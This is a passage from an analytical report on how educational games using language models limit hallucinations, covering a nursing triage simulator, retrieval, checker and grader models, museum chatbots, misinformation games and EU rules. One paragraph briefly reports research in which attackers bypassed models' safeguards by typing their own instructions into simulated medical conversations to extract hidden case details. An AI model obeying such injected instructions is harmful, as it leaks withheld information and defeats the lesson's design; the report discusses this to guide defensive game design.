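Errors in how the patient behaved (the top three rows) fell from 29 to 2, while errors about his symptoms, timeline and history fell only from 43 to 19. The errors that remain common matter most for learning triage, because students use this information to decide how urgent a case is. They are also harder to notice than a patient who suddenly talks like a doctor, because a patient who says his fever began yesterday instead of last week still sounds normal.

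For a student, 19 clinical errors in 125 replies is still a lot. If every reply carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such error in a ten-question interview would be:

1 − (1 − 19/125)¹⁰ ≈ 81%

The figure for an ordinary interview may be lower, because some of the test questions were deliberately difficult and errors may cluster on a few of them. In an earlier test to choose a model, the same team rated 45 of GPT-4o's 50 replies as fully consistent with the script. Version 1 also used GPT-4o, but it gave inconsistent replies to most of the later questions. Provocative questions explain only part of this gap, since more than half of Version 1's errors concerned the patient's case. The two tests also used different instructions. An error rate for GPT-4o playing a patient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the prompt.

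The improvement from Version 1 to Version 2 is too large to dismiss, but the test probably overstates it. One rater was the lead developer, who had made the changes, and the other had helped identify the problems and had retested the revised replies. The example dialogues for the malaria case showed the patient confirming his cough and fever, and at least one evaluation question asked whether he had a cough, so the examples gave the new version something close to the right answer. The test covered only two of the eight cases, so nobody knows whether the others improved as much.

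Because the team introduced all the changes together, the study can't show which ones worked. Adding case facts probably reduced guessing, and the limits on the role probably made the model break character less often. Lowering the temperature, which reduces randomness, is less certain to help. It makes the model choose the most likely continuation more often, which is useful when that continuation is right. But if the model tends to deny the cough, a lower temperature will make the patient deny it more consistently. Lowering the temperature needn't reduce empathy, since Chan and colleagues cite a study by Aster and colleagues that found no significant difference in empathy between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

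Version 2 leaked no hidden information, but only some of the questions tried to obtain it, and a determined student can try many more. Chan and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past leading models' safeguards more than 90% of the time by typing their own instructions into simulated medical conversations. It is safer to leave the diagnosis out of the patient's instructions and include only his symptoms, though the model might still guess the diagnosis.

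Students rated Version 2 as easier to use. Among first-time users, the average usability score rose from 58 to 66 out of 100. But Version 2 also had a better interface, and 95% of the second group answered the questionnaire, compared with 49% of the first. The study did not test whether students became better at triage.

For methods beyond prompting, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Li and Lebai Lutfi of 39 studies of simulated patients. Fine-tuning reduced hallucination rates to between 0.31% and 5%. Connecting the model to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, produced a 16.02% improvement in a measure of whether the right item is among the top results. The fine-tuning rates are much lower than Version 2's 16.8%, but the underlying studies differ in their patients, questions and definitions of hallucination, so they don't show that fine-tuning would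 have beaten prompting in Hong Kong.

### Looking up the facts

A patient's case fits on a page, so the game can send all of it with every question. A whole book or a hospital's complete guidelines may be too long for that, and this is where retrieval-augmented generation becomes useful. *Malinowski's Lens*, an educational game about anthropology, is built around it. The player becomes Bronisław Malinowski, who did fieldwork on the Trobriand Islands in the western Pacific between 1915 and 1918, and the approved source is his book *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*. As Hoffmann, John and colleagues (2026), in *Playing the Monograph*, explain, the game works as follows:

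1. Before play, a program turns the book's text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The program stores these lists in a database along with the passages.
3. When the player chooses one of three suggested actions or types another, the game searches the database for passages with a related meaning.
4. It puts the passages it finds into a prompt that also states the teaching goals.
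5. GPT-4o writes the next scene from that prompt, and an image model illustrates it.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that this design reduces hallucinations, and it very likely does, because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But they did not publish error counts with and without retrieval, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

The search can fail first, because it finds passages that resemble the player's words but may not contain the answer. In the triage game, if a player asks "Has he been anywhere hot lately?", the search might return the hospital's advice on heatstroke instead of the page about malaria regions. The model would then write a fluent reply about drinking water. Better search helps, and so does having designers attach the important passages to particular scenes so no search is needed.

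Retrieval can put the right passage in the prompt, but the model may still fail to use it. The narrators in Ma and colleagues' film stories contradicted facts in their instructions, and the Hong Kong patient still got his own symptoms wrong after the developers had added more of the case.

The hardest problem arises when the approved source has no answer. Players of *Malinowski's Lens* can type any action, such as asking a villager what she thinks of the visiting anthropologist. If the book doesn't record her opinion, the model will probably invent one that sounds like Malinowski's prose, because the game still has to reply. Developers can tell the model to say that the source has no answer, or let the character decline to answer. Otherwise the invented opinion looks as well founded as the passages around it.

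Grounding makes a story only as accurate as its source, and a source can also be one-sided. *Argonauts* presents the islanders as one European, Malinowski, saw them, so a model that follows the book faithfully will repeat his view. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this in the pictures, which show Malinowski in detail and the islanders only as silhouettes, so that players notice who is describing them.

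It is hard to infer the game's accuracy from players' quiz scores. *Designing and Evaluating Malinowski's Lens* (Hoffmann, John and Fillies, 2025) reports that ten people without a background in anthropology averaged 7.5 out of 10 on the quiz. According to the later paper, the program generates the ten questions and adapts most of them to what the player has encountered. If a scene contained an invented custom, the player could be tested on it and score points for remembering it. A fixed set of questions written by an anthropologist from the book would avoid this.

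### Facts in the program, words from the model

With retrieval, the model still determines what happens. A hybrid engine moves some of those decisions to a program, which stores the facts and rules and determines what is true at each moment. The model turns this into dialogue. In the triage game, for example, the player could type "Been abroad recently?" A model would classify this as a question about travel, and the program would look up the answer in the patient's file, which contains a trip to a malaria region. A second request would then instruct the model to phrase that answer as a tired, worried man would.

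This protects the most important fact, but the model can still make errors when it classifies the question and when it writes the reply. If it mistakes the question for one about work, the patient will talk about his job. The reply may also add that he took his tablets every day, which the file doesn't mention. Designers must also foresee what players will ask, because the model makes up an answer when a question matches no entry.

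*An Architecture for Interactive Storytelling in the Domain of Care Training* (Mislimi, 2025) presents an engine of this kind for training caregivers. Rules and story trees keep the plot coherent and respond to the player's choices, while an LLM writes text to suit the situation. The engine's clinical benefit has not yet been evaluated. *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games* describes *ChatRPG v3*, an entertainment game that can follow an existing written adventure. The game stores the story's milestones, what each one depends on and the conditions for reaching it, and five LLM agents use this plan as they share the game master's work. Such a plan can stop the finale from coming before the clue that explains it, but a character can still say something false between two milestones.

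*Designing Meaningful AI-Generated Dialogue*, by de Visser, Bouwer and Swartjes, describes *Detective Duck*, a game whose program controls what each character can reveal. Players have to persuade hesitant witnesses and check alibis, and a model with a separate prompt judges whether they have shown the relevant skill. The game changes the witness's instructions to release the clue only after they have. This ties progress to the learning goal, which is more useful in a lesson than releasing clues after a certain number of turns. Interviews with experts were mostly positive, but some dialogue was still inconsistent or departed from the designers' intentions.

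None of these three projects reports how many errors its design prevents. The nearest figure comes from *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, whose detective game had about two thirds fewer critical errors with its knowledge tree than without it. The game's checker looked for the planned clue, so a reply could include that clue and still contain something invented.

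### A second model as checker

A checker that looks for contradictions could close this gap. The auditors in Ma and colleagues' test of film stories compared each reply with a ledger of established facts and ended the run when they confirmed a conflict. A game could instead have the model generate a new reply before the player sees the contradictory one, and keep the rejected reply's facts out of the ledger so they don't mislead the model later.

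People disputed only four of 100 results from the auditors. But that was in a benchmark, where nobody had to wait for a reply, and it doesn't show how well the auditors would work in a live lesson. A hypothetical checker might catch 80% of bad replies and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. In Version 2 of the Hong Kong game, 168 of every 1,000 replies were bad. The checker would send back about 134 of those for rewriting, along with about 42 good replies, and about 34 bad replies would still reach students. The final error rate would be about 3.4%, or higher if some of the rewritten replies were wrong too.

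This method works best on script errors, because the checker can compare the reply with the script. To catch a factual error, such as the mentor's remark about touch, it needs either a reliable source or its own knowledge, and a checker similar to the model that wrote the reply may make the same mistakes. It also needs information about which falsehoods the designers planned. Otherwise it will correct the patient's sister, whose mistaken belief about malaria is part of the lesson.

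Every additional check also takes time. Players of *Malinowski's Lens* already wait 40 to 50 seconds for each scene, partly because the game generates a picture. That may be bearable in a slow adventure with something to read on the loading screen, but it would be too long in a conversation with a simulated patient.

### A second model as grader

Some games use a model to judge the player instead of the story. In En-join, the solar-power game, the five small models that Isaza-Giraldo and colleagues tested had overall accuracies of 53% to 79%. These totals conceal very different kinds of mistake:

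| Model | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 71% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B | 71% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 69% |

Mistral would accept almost any idea, so pupils would rarely learn that theirs was wrong. Qwen would hardly ever approve a bad idea but would discourage many pupils who had a good one. Developers have to decide which mistake does more harm in a given lesson. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In all 20 attempts, Qwen rejected the idea of charging an electric car and using its battery when there is less sun, although the expert had approved it.

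A wrong verdict can come with a misleading explanation. Llama accepted "Play acoustic guitar" in some attempts, once on the grounds that an electric guitar uses more energy. This is true, but it suggests to the player that the task was to save energy, when it was to move consumption to sunny hours.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which called for solutions that were both effective and pro-social, meaning considerate towards the community. But six of the nine answers marked good in the answer key met only one of these criteria. Qwen accepted the three that met both in all 60 attempts, and all 84 of its rejections of good answers were among the other six. If only the three counted as good, its accuracy would rise from 76% to 89% (321 of 360 attempts). Qwen may therefore seem harsh partly because it followed the prompt literally. Before replacing a grader, developers should check that its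 instructions match what the teacher means.

Isaza-Giraldo and colleagues suggest combining Phi-4 and Qwen. One simple version, which can be calculated from their published results, passes an answer if either model accepts it. Judged by the original key, it would accept 84% of good answers and reject 86% of bad ones. Its overall accuracy would be 85%, compared with 79% for Phi-4 alone. That is encouraging, but the rule was chosen after seeing the results for only 18 answers, so it may not work as well on new ones. The models also share some errors. For example, both always rejected the suggestion to switch off non-essential air conditioning during the crisis.

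Accuracy also varied between levels. Phi-4 was right 97% of the time on the level about the forgetful baker but only 60% of the time on the one about the city's air conditioners. A developer who tested only the baker's level would greatly overestimate the grader's accuracy. In any game where a verdict opens the next scene, as in *Detective Duck*, one wrong judgment can let a player advance without learning the lesson or stop a competent player from continuing.

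### How the measurements compare

Tripathi and Kapralos list hallucination risk and limited validation evidence among the main weaknesses of current adaptive learning systems, and there are likewise few figures for games. Those figures also measure different things, since a SINE story that fails is discarded, while an inconsistent reply from the Hong Kong patient reaches a student. Most of the tests of live dialogue used GPT-4o or older and smaller models, so newer models may make fewer errors to begin with and gain less from each safeguard.

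| Method | Measured effect | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests and repair before play (SINE) | 68% to 86% of cases pass all three tests | 14% to 32% fail; the story around the questions may still contain false statements |
| Stages that educators can edit (SceneCraft) | No error rate published | Whatever the educator overlooks |
| Detailed instructions and fixed format (depression game) | Misconceptions fall from 1.81 to 1.63 out of 5 straight after play; no control group | No count of inaccurate scenes; suicide left out |
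| Package of prompt, memory, randomness and filter changes (Hong Kong game) | Inconsistent replies fall from 62.4% to 16.8% | 21 of 125 replies, 19 of them about the patient's case |
| RAG (*Malinowski's Lens*) | No comparison published | Wrong passage, ignored passage or silent source |
| Knowledge tree with three models (detective game) | Critical errors fall from 17.80% to 6.27% of replies | Mostly invented people, places and leads |
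| Model as checker (film stories) | People dispute 4 of 100 results | No test during live play |
| Small model as grader (En-join) | 53% to 79% accuracy | 21% to 47% wrong verdicts, partly because of an unclear prompt |

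## Can a game use unreliable or false text for teaching?

Every safeguard with published figures still lets some errors through. Some designers therefore ask whether they could use a model's fabrications in a game instead of trying to remove them all.

### Fiction that absorbs mistakes

Players judge a game by its own logic, so they accept a hero who grows stronger by eating a mushroom. In *Reconceptualizing LLM-Induced Hallucinations as Game Features*, Vi, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model's hallucinations need not be faults if the designers build a game world that accommodates them. They illustrate this with three entertainment games.

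A game can keep conversations short, on a single subject and free of facts that a player could check. In *Suck Up!*, a comedy about a vampire who has to talk people into letting him in, every conversation takes place on a doorstep, and an annoyed resident shuts the door before the model has generated much that its later replies could contradict. A game can also make its world or characters irrational. In *1001 Nights*, the player tells stories to a king who kills a new bride every day, so a strange reply from the model seems in character.

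In a popular livestream of *Suck Up!*, a player claimed to be a resident's nephew and gave the matching surname. The resident accused him of making it up and ended the conversation. The audience found this funny, whether the model had made an error about its own character's name or was portraying a suspicious man.

These are Vi and colleagues' interpretations of finished games, and they did not test how players reacted to the errors. Their first method also works partly by hiding errors, since they write that having fewer checkable details makes deviations "less detectable as hallucinations". Missing an error does no harm to someone playing a comedy, but it matters for a trainee nurse. An irrational world doesn't help with factual errors either. If an eccentric mentor says that malaria spreads by touch, players may believe it, or they may learn to ignore the mentor's correct statements too.

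Vi and colleagues accept this limit. They warn that hallucinations in serious and educational games can spread misinformation and defeat the game's purpose, and they want designers to tell players that the model may be wrong. Their argument is still useful for the parts of a serious game with no facts to get wrong, though an experiment in a Copenhagen museum found that those parts can be difficult to identify.

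### A striking worker from a novel

The Workers Museum has a group of mannequins representing strikers in the late nineteenth century, and most visitors walked straight past them. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material for an Interactive Museum Installation*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) tried to make the mannequins interactive with ChatGPT. Visitors spoke to a mannequin, a researcher typed in what they said, and ChatGPT read its answer aloud.

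The first round had three workers. All of them drew on historical material from the museum, but they had different instructions for questions that the material didn't answer:

- Lars had to say he knew nothing about that and request another question.
- Jørgen had to steer the conversation to a related subject that the material covered.
- Erik had no instructions for this case.

Eight young people aged 12 to 28 and two members of the museum's education team asked 108 questions in total. Most of them liked Erik best. Lars could not say what his favourite food was or whether he had pets. The two museum employees had worried about false information beforehand, but they too soon became frustrated with Lars and much preferred Erik.

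Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors in the answers, but found ten departures from the instructions. The lack of errors is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If each answer had the same independent chance of error, 108 correct answers would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.7% (0.973¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.05). Many of the questions were also about feelings and daily life, where there was little to get wrong. In several sessions, the characters said that information came from the museum's material when it did not. A false statement about what a museum has published is arguably a factual error, and it lends the museum's authority to something the model made up.

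Visitors kept asking personal questions, so the second round included a novel. A worker called Mads was given historical material and the novel and told to answer as its hero, while another called Jens was given only factual articles. *If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026) identifies the novel as Martin Andersen Nexø's *Pelle the Conqueror*. When a visitor asked about his childhood, Jens spoke in general terms about poverty and cramped apartments. Mads said that his mother had died when he was little, that he had worked on Swedish farms with his father, Lasse, and that they had left for Denmark to find a better life. The visitor preferred Mads because he seemed more human.

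The novel works here as an authored script that gives the model a childhood to describe. The model has less to invent, and anyone with the book can check its answers. But the test involved only three 14-year-old girls, and five of the 38 answers departed from the instructions. The girls also could not clearly tell how the two characters' answers differed, apparently because Jens sometimes invented a family of his own. This is a problem for the whole approach because it relies on visitors knowing when they are listening to fiction.

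Løvlie defends the approach by arguing that restricting a chatbot to approved sources can defeat its purpose. The National Gallery of Denmark restricted its chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen in this way, and it couldn't answer most questions visitors might ask. The museum had to print cards with questions the chatbot could answer. A fictional worker can talk freely, and Løvlie argues that if he says he loves sushi, the mistake matters less than if a museum guide had made it.

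Most visitors would notice the sushi, but a subtler error is harder to catch. If the worker says he earns twice his real weekly wage, he still sounds normal, and the visitor leaves with a wrong idea of what the strike was about. Readers also seem to pick up more false facts from realistic stories than from fantastic ones, so a believable worker may mislead people more than a fantasy character would.

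A student project for the National Museum of Denmark avoids most of this difficulty. Visitors choose a rune, and a Viking sorceress voiced by an LLM recites a prophecy in verse, which they can take home on a postcard. Hardly anyone would mistake a prophecy about their own future for historical fact. Only the ritual and the style of the verse need to be accurate, because those are what visitors can learn about.

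### Players who question the narrator

Løvlie also proposes deliberately unreliable characters. A striker, a factory owner and a police officer could each give their own version of the strike, and visitors would have to decide whom to believe. A science museum could have an oil lobbyist character whose rhetoric visitors learn to see through. Løvlie admits that such characters would have to make clear that they are unreliable without stepping out of their roles, which is hard to guarantee when a model writes the lines.

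The game about the murder of Moritz Schlick applies a similar idea to the narrator. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* describe exhibiting it in Vienna for two months. Visitors picked one of five models as narrator, travelled back to 1936 and tried to find out why Schlick was murdered, choosing among four actions on each of ten turns. They could then play again with another model. The designers gave the models very little history because they wanted players to see what each model came up with. They had dropped free typing after early tests in which the narrator let every action succeed, including a team member's attempt to overthrow the Austrian government single-handedly.

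Most of the narrators correctly named the murderer, Schlick's former student Johann Nelböck. They also invented people and included others who were already dead. Llama 3.1 wrote in one opening scene that Hindenburg's health was improving, two years after his death. The researchers compared 115 openings from nine models and found large differences in emphasis. Schlick's name appeared in every opening by Claude Sonnet 4 and in none by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

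The models also gave conflicting accounts of the motive, which is more useful for a history lesson than a wrong date. ChatGPT's story stressed right-wing ideology. When the researchers asked Grok to check the record of that game, its answer called the motives "personal and psychological, not directly political". Historians still debate the motive. Nelböck had a personal grudge and a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but one scholar argues that Schlick's political opponents exploited his instability. Nelböck claimed a political motive in court, probably to get a lighter sentence. A student who reads two confident but conflicting explanations has a good reason to ask what the evidence is.

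However, comparing narrators exposes only the points on which they differ. If all five repeat the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Many visitors had never heard of the murder, so they could hardly tell which of the supposed witnesses were dead or invented. Anyone who tried only one narrator had nothing to compare, and 34 of the 206 recorded sessions ended after the opening scene.

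One young woman had a much stronger reaction. She said that she had drifted into the role of a Nazi leader without noticing and then couldn't get out of it. She felt deeply shocked, played again with another model, and compared the experience to having "false memories". Jahrmann and colleagues did not measure what players remembered or believed afterwards, so nobody knows how common such a reaction is. They learned of hers through conversations with players on guided tours of the exhibition, and a visitor who came alone might not have told anyone about a similar reaction.

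### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

The most established use of false text for teaching is in games about misinformation. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 of them. Seven make the player a villain, as in *Bad News*, where players spread falsehoods on simulated social media with tactics such as impersonation and appeals to emotion. This approach is based on inoculation theory, which holds that people who meet a weak dose of manipulation, along with an explanation of how it works, should resist it better later. Only one of the 54 games let players create content with generative AI, so research on LLMs in such games is at an early stage.

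In *Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), two players compete for the trust of a fictional country during an epidemic. One, the Influencer, promotes a traditional remedy that lacks rigorous testing and may write any falsehood that helps. The other, the Journalist, tries to refute the claims and defends a new drug that had mixed results in clinical trials. Both write freely over four rounds. After each message, GPT-4o writes the reactions of five citizens with different personalities and scores how far they trust each side.

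*Design and Evaluation of a Generative AI-Enhanced Serious Game for Digital Literacy* (Chernbumroong, Intawong and colleagues, 2026) describes another game, in which the player is a novice fact-checker. Specialists prepared the false news items, and GPT-4 generates the residents' replies. If the player accepts a claim that herbal medicine cures COVID-19, a resident says that he has bought some and told his family about it. The residents describe more serious consequences when the player's judgment is worse. Another character explains how to judge sources by their currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

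| | *Breaking the News* | Fact-checker game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 47 adults, average age 26 | 30 undergraduates |
| Comparison group | 50 adults who read 40 posts that they knew to be misinformation | 30 undergraduates in a teacher-led lesson on the same topics |
| Main test | Sorting 20 headlines into real and fake | 40 questions on digital literacy and judging news |
| Result | Players improved from 11.5 to 12.5; readers did not improve significantly | Players gained 12.10 points and the other students 9.43 |
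| Later follow-up | None | None |

Guessing would give 10 out of 20 on the headline test, so the players of *Breaking the News* went from slightly above chance to slightly further above it. Tang and colleagues compared each group only with its own earlier scores. The players improved significantly and the readers did not, but this does not prove that the game worked better than reading, especially as the two groups signed up separately. The readers nevertheless became more confident that they could recognise misinformation, while the players did not.

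The fact-checker game has a more direct comparison, and the difference of 2.67 points is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers assigned students by course section and analysed only those who finished. They also did not test a version with scripted characters, so the advantage may come from playing a game and have little to do with the LLM. Many test questions covered the concepts taught, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that students would spot more false posts on their own phones. The effects of *Bad News*, which uses no LLM, have lasted up to three months, but neither of these newer games has a comparable result.

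Neither study supports leaving hallucinations in a game. The falsehoods that taught something were intentional, written by specialists or by players who knew they were lying. Both teams tried to keep the model's own mistakes out of the lesson. Chernbumroong and colleagues used a second check to reject replies that didn't fit the scenario, but they did not measure the accuracy of the remaining text. Tang and colleagues let the model express opinions instead of supplying facts, which limits the damage it can do, but they point out that it can still mislead. If a citizen makes up a bad reason for trusting a post, the player may conclude that bad arguments work.

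### Practice at writing falsehoods

An Influencer in Tang and colleagues' study said they grew more confident at generating misinformation during the game. Another was struck by how little it takes to start a rumour. However, on a media skills questionnaire, the players as a group did not rate their ability to produce influential content significantly higher after the game. This is somewhat reassuring, but self-ratings are a poor measure of how well players can deceive others.

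Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether knowing manipulation tactics can help an attacker. They compiled persuasion tactics from more than 200,000 fact-checked claims and gave them to a model that wrote false news. Judges rated the average believability of its claims at 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, up from 2.68 without the tactics. Teaching the judges the same tactics lowered their belief by 0.60, which more than cancelled the gain. However, the judges were language models imitating people, because the researchers did not want to show real participants so much deliberately persuasive false content.

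Knowing the tactics is therefore somewhat useful to a liar, though probably not very useful to one who can already ask a chatbot for help. A pupil who writes false posts about an invented remedy for an invented virus also finishes with nothing ready to publish. The risk is greater in a game about real vaccines, because the player would leave with polished false arguments. *Sword and Shield* (2025) is a game for five players, one of whom is secretly the "Disinformer". Players can use a search engine and a built-in chatbot while they try to persuade the others. Designers of such games need to decide what the chatbot may write.

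A more common worry is that players will start to distrust everything. Some players of *Breaking the News* said they had become warier of authoritative sources after seeing opponents fake them. The published headline score combines real and fake headlines, so it can't show whether this also made them doubt true news. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis which found that earlier inoculation games made players more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. They also cite a later meta-analysis that did find an improvement.

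Their own experiment with people used a written lesson and short exercises instead of a game. It involved 749 American adults, some of whom also received a reminder that persuasive language does not prove a claim false. Belief in true claims barely changed in any group. Participants who learned the tactics and got the reminder told true from false slightly better than those with no lesson, but the difference could be due to chance. The gain was larger for claims on subjects they didn't know. One of the two language models the researchers tested became more doubtful of true claims when it was taught the tactics without the reminder. Adding one sentence to a game's instructions takes little effort, so designers might as well include the reminder.

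### Telling players, and correcting them afterwards

A game that leaves false text in place depends on players knowing that it may be false. A notice on the first screen is unlikely to be enough, since readers of fiction tend to ignore such warnings. Løvlie describes museum visitors using an image-recognition system that labelled a picture of open-heart surgery as a guitar and a spear as a flute. Many didn't notice the errors, and others doubted their own interpretation instead of the computer's. Players therefore need a task that makes them check, such as marking each doubtful statement and looking it up before they can go on.

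They also need a debriefing. Tang and colleagues recommend one in which players go over their tactics and see a model rebuttal, but they did not test it. Debriefings can reduce belief in false news, but after a game with live generation the teacher first has to find the errors. If 30 pupils each receive 20 replies of 60 words, that makes 36,000 words of story. A teacher reading 240 words a minute would need two and a half hours to get through them, and the debriefing usually has to start within minutes.

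The teacher can still correct the errors that are easy to foresee. After the triage game, the teacher can tell the whole class that mosquitoes spread malaria, whatever each pupil's mentor said. Each pupil can also bring one surprising claim from their session for the class to trace where it came from, though this would miss false claims that nobody found surprising. The exercise would suit the Schlick game well, because that game is meant to teach pupils how a model presents history.

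### Medical training and young children

Medical training can use falsehoods as long as the designers choose them, as they did with the sister's myth in the triage game. A senior colleague who gives bad advice could be equally useful, since nurses sometimes have to contradict their superiors. The designers would need to write the bad advice, a way for the player to discover that it is wrong, and the correction. If the model makes an unplanned mistake, the game includes neither a way to discover it nor a correction.

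Real hallucinations could still serve as teaching material once someone has found them. Suppose the triage game includes an AI assistant that summarises patient files, and an instructor has collected summaries in which a real model left out a trip or invented an allergy. Trainees have to compare each summary with the file. They could find every error by reading carefully, without needing knowledge they don't yet have, and the instructor would know which errors each trainee had missed. The exercise seems worth testing because people do rely on these systems. Løvlie cites a 2023 survey in which 78% of participants were willing to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

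With young children, the case for unreliable text is much weaker. Abed and colleagues discuss an earlier review of 15 studies of misinformation games, only two of which involved minors. The girls who talked to Mads and Jens were 14 and still couldn't clearly tell the novel from the factual articles. Younger children know less about the world, and a false statement can become more believable to them just because they have heard it before. A character who is always wrong about things they already know, such as one who insists that cows lay eggs, would probably be harmless and might amuse them. The designers should write those mistakes themselves, because a model that improvises could just as easily make mistakes about a subject the children know nothing about.

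## What checks do teachers, developers and regulators add?

When designers write a character's mistakes themselves, a specialist can read and approve them before any child plays. People are good at judgments that are hard to automate. A nurse who knows the lesson can tell that the sister's mistake about malaria belongs in the story but the mentor's doesn't. The professionals who played *College Tales* noticed that recovery from depression came too easily, although no sentence in the story was false.

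Experts recommend human checking far more often than they measure it. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found that human oversight was among the remedies most often named in that field. But only five of their 21 sources were empirical, and those mostly compared models or tested technical remedies, so they give little idea of how many errors a human reviewer catches.

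### Experts, teachers and pupils

An expert can approve the script but not every line that a model later generates from it. Outside experts reviewed the cases in the Hong Kong nursing game, but even the improved patient sometimes contradicted those cases. Reading a sample of sessions helps but can miss rare errors. If a dangerous error occurs in 2% of sessions, an expert who reads 50 sessions and recognises every error in them still has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

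A teacher is present during play but has too much to read. If 30 pupils each receive 20 replies in half an hour, that is one reply every three seconds. A dashboard can flag suspicious replies, but if it wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the teacher gets about one false alarm a minute.

Pupils read every reply they receive, so a button for reporting doubtful lines is useful. However, the learners in Li and colleagues' experiment left most errors unreported, so a lesson without reports may still have contained many errors. Teachers can learn more by asking the whole class one question after the triage game, such as how malaria spreads. The answers reveal a false belief even if nobody noticed the sentence that caused it.

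### Review during development

*Supporting Serious Game Development with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the making of a serious game into eight stages. People already test the game at several of them, but mainly for playability, bugs and whether the finished game achieves its purpose. No stage is specifically for checking facts, so developers have to add this work themselves. It could fit in as follows:

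| Stage | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Teacher | Whether the learning goal needs live text at all |
| Design | Subject expert | Facts, planned falsehoods and what an answer must not leave out |
| Prototyping | Subject expert, as a player | The impression that the whole story gives |
| User feedback | Pupils and members of the groups portrayed | Misunderstandings and clichés |
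| Development | Developers | Whether the model's instructions still match what the expert approved |
| Testing | Developers and expert | Replies to a fixed set of questions, each asked many times |
| Using | Teachers and pupils | Doubtful lines, and what the class believes afterwards |
| Evaluation | Teachers and researchers | Whether players reached the learning goal, and which errors recurred |

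The text of a conventional game is complete before the last test, but with live generation the model writes much of it at the "using" stage, when the expert is no longer there to check it. Tripathi and Kapralos conclude that ordinary software testing can't guarantee the quality of systems that generate content and keep changing. They recommend building such systems from separate parts that people can audit one at a time. In the triage game, an expert could then check the patient's file separately from his dialogue.

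### Records that make an error traceable

Suppose a teacher reports that the mentor said malaria spreads by touch. To find the cause, the developers need the exchange, the full instructions the model received and any passages the game retrieved. If the player suggested touch first, the developers should work on reducing the model's sycophancy. If the search returned a page about another disease, they should fix the search. If the approved facts omitted mosquitoes, someone has to add them.

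A source list makes that last check quick by recording the source of each fact in the script, who approved it and when. It should also mark the intended falsehoods, so that nobody later "corrects" the sister. Once an error is confirmed, the developers can search the session logs for it and tell the affected classes, as well as fixing it for future players.

They also need to record the exact model, its settings and the prompt version. Even then, the conversation may go differently when repeated, so they have to run it many times. Tripathi and Kapralos add that a small change in a learner's wording can produce a very different answer, which is a reason to test several phrasings of each question.

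These records become outdated when the model changes. A game that uses a company's model over the internet may get a new version that is better in general but worse at staying in the patient's role, so the developers should repeat their tests before switching. The Hong Kong team's 25 questions, each asked five times, would be a practical set to reuse, though it would catch only large changes. If the true error rate rose from 17% to 25%, comparing two sets of 125 replies would probably not show a statistically significant difference. A model that runs on the school's own computers, like the small ones tested for En-join, stays the same until someone replaces it.

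Logs can also expose private things that children type into a game. Developers should keep only the log data they need to trace errors and protect pupils, and restrict who can read it.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

Three sets of official rules are most relevant to these games, but none includes a general standard for how accurate a generated story must be.

| Rules | Binding? | Do they cover games? | Factual accuracy | Stereotypes |
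|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure (Article 50) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if a model talks to players or generates content | Fact-checking matters only for an exception to labelling | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in education | Yes, but only from 2 December 2027 | Only games with a listed use, such as evaluating learning | Accuracy requirements for the system | Duty to address harmful or discriminatory bias |
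| Product safety standards for England | No | Yes, if the product uses generative AI in education | No separate standard | Only through references to equality and data protection rules |

UNESCO and UNICEF publish guidance on AI in education and AI for children, but it doesn't legally bind game developers. The European Commission's updated advice to teachers on AI and data is also non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

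### Telling players that a character is AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt an AI-driven NPC in a single-player game if it is clear that no other person can take part and the use of AI is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A hospital's game for trained staff might qualify for the Commission's exemption, but a game for nine-year-olds probably wouldn't. The same character can therefore need a notice in one game and not in another, as a games lawyer points out in Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*.

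The notice must be easy for children to understand, and saying only "this system uses LLMs" is not enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary where children use the system. The character must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is. A developer who has instructed the senior nurse character never to leave its role must therefore make an exception for when a pupil asks whether the nurse is real.

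Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks in generated content, including text, so that software can detect its origin. The Commission exempts content that a game generates in real time and that nobody records or stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and players know the content is AI-generated. A developer who keeps session logs to trace errors may therefore lose the exemption.

Historical characters with realistic faces or voices can fall under the rules on deep fakes, which cover images, audio and video but not text. Works that are evidently fictional may use a less obtrusive label, but the Commission wants the ordinary label when a deep fake is both creative and informative. A lifelike talking Anne Frank in a history lesson would probably need the ordinary label.

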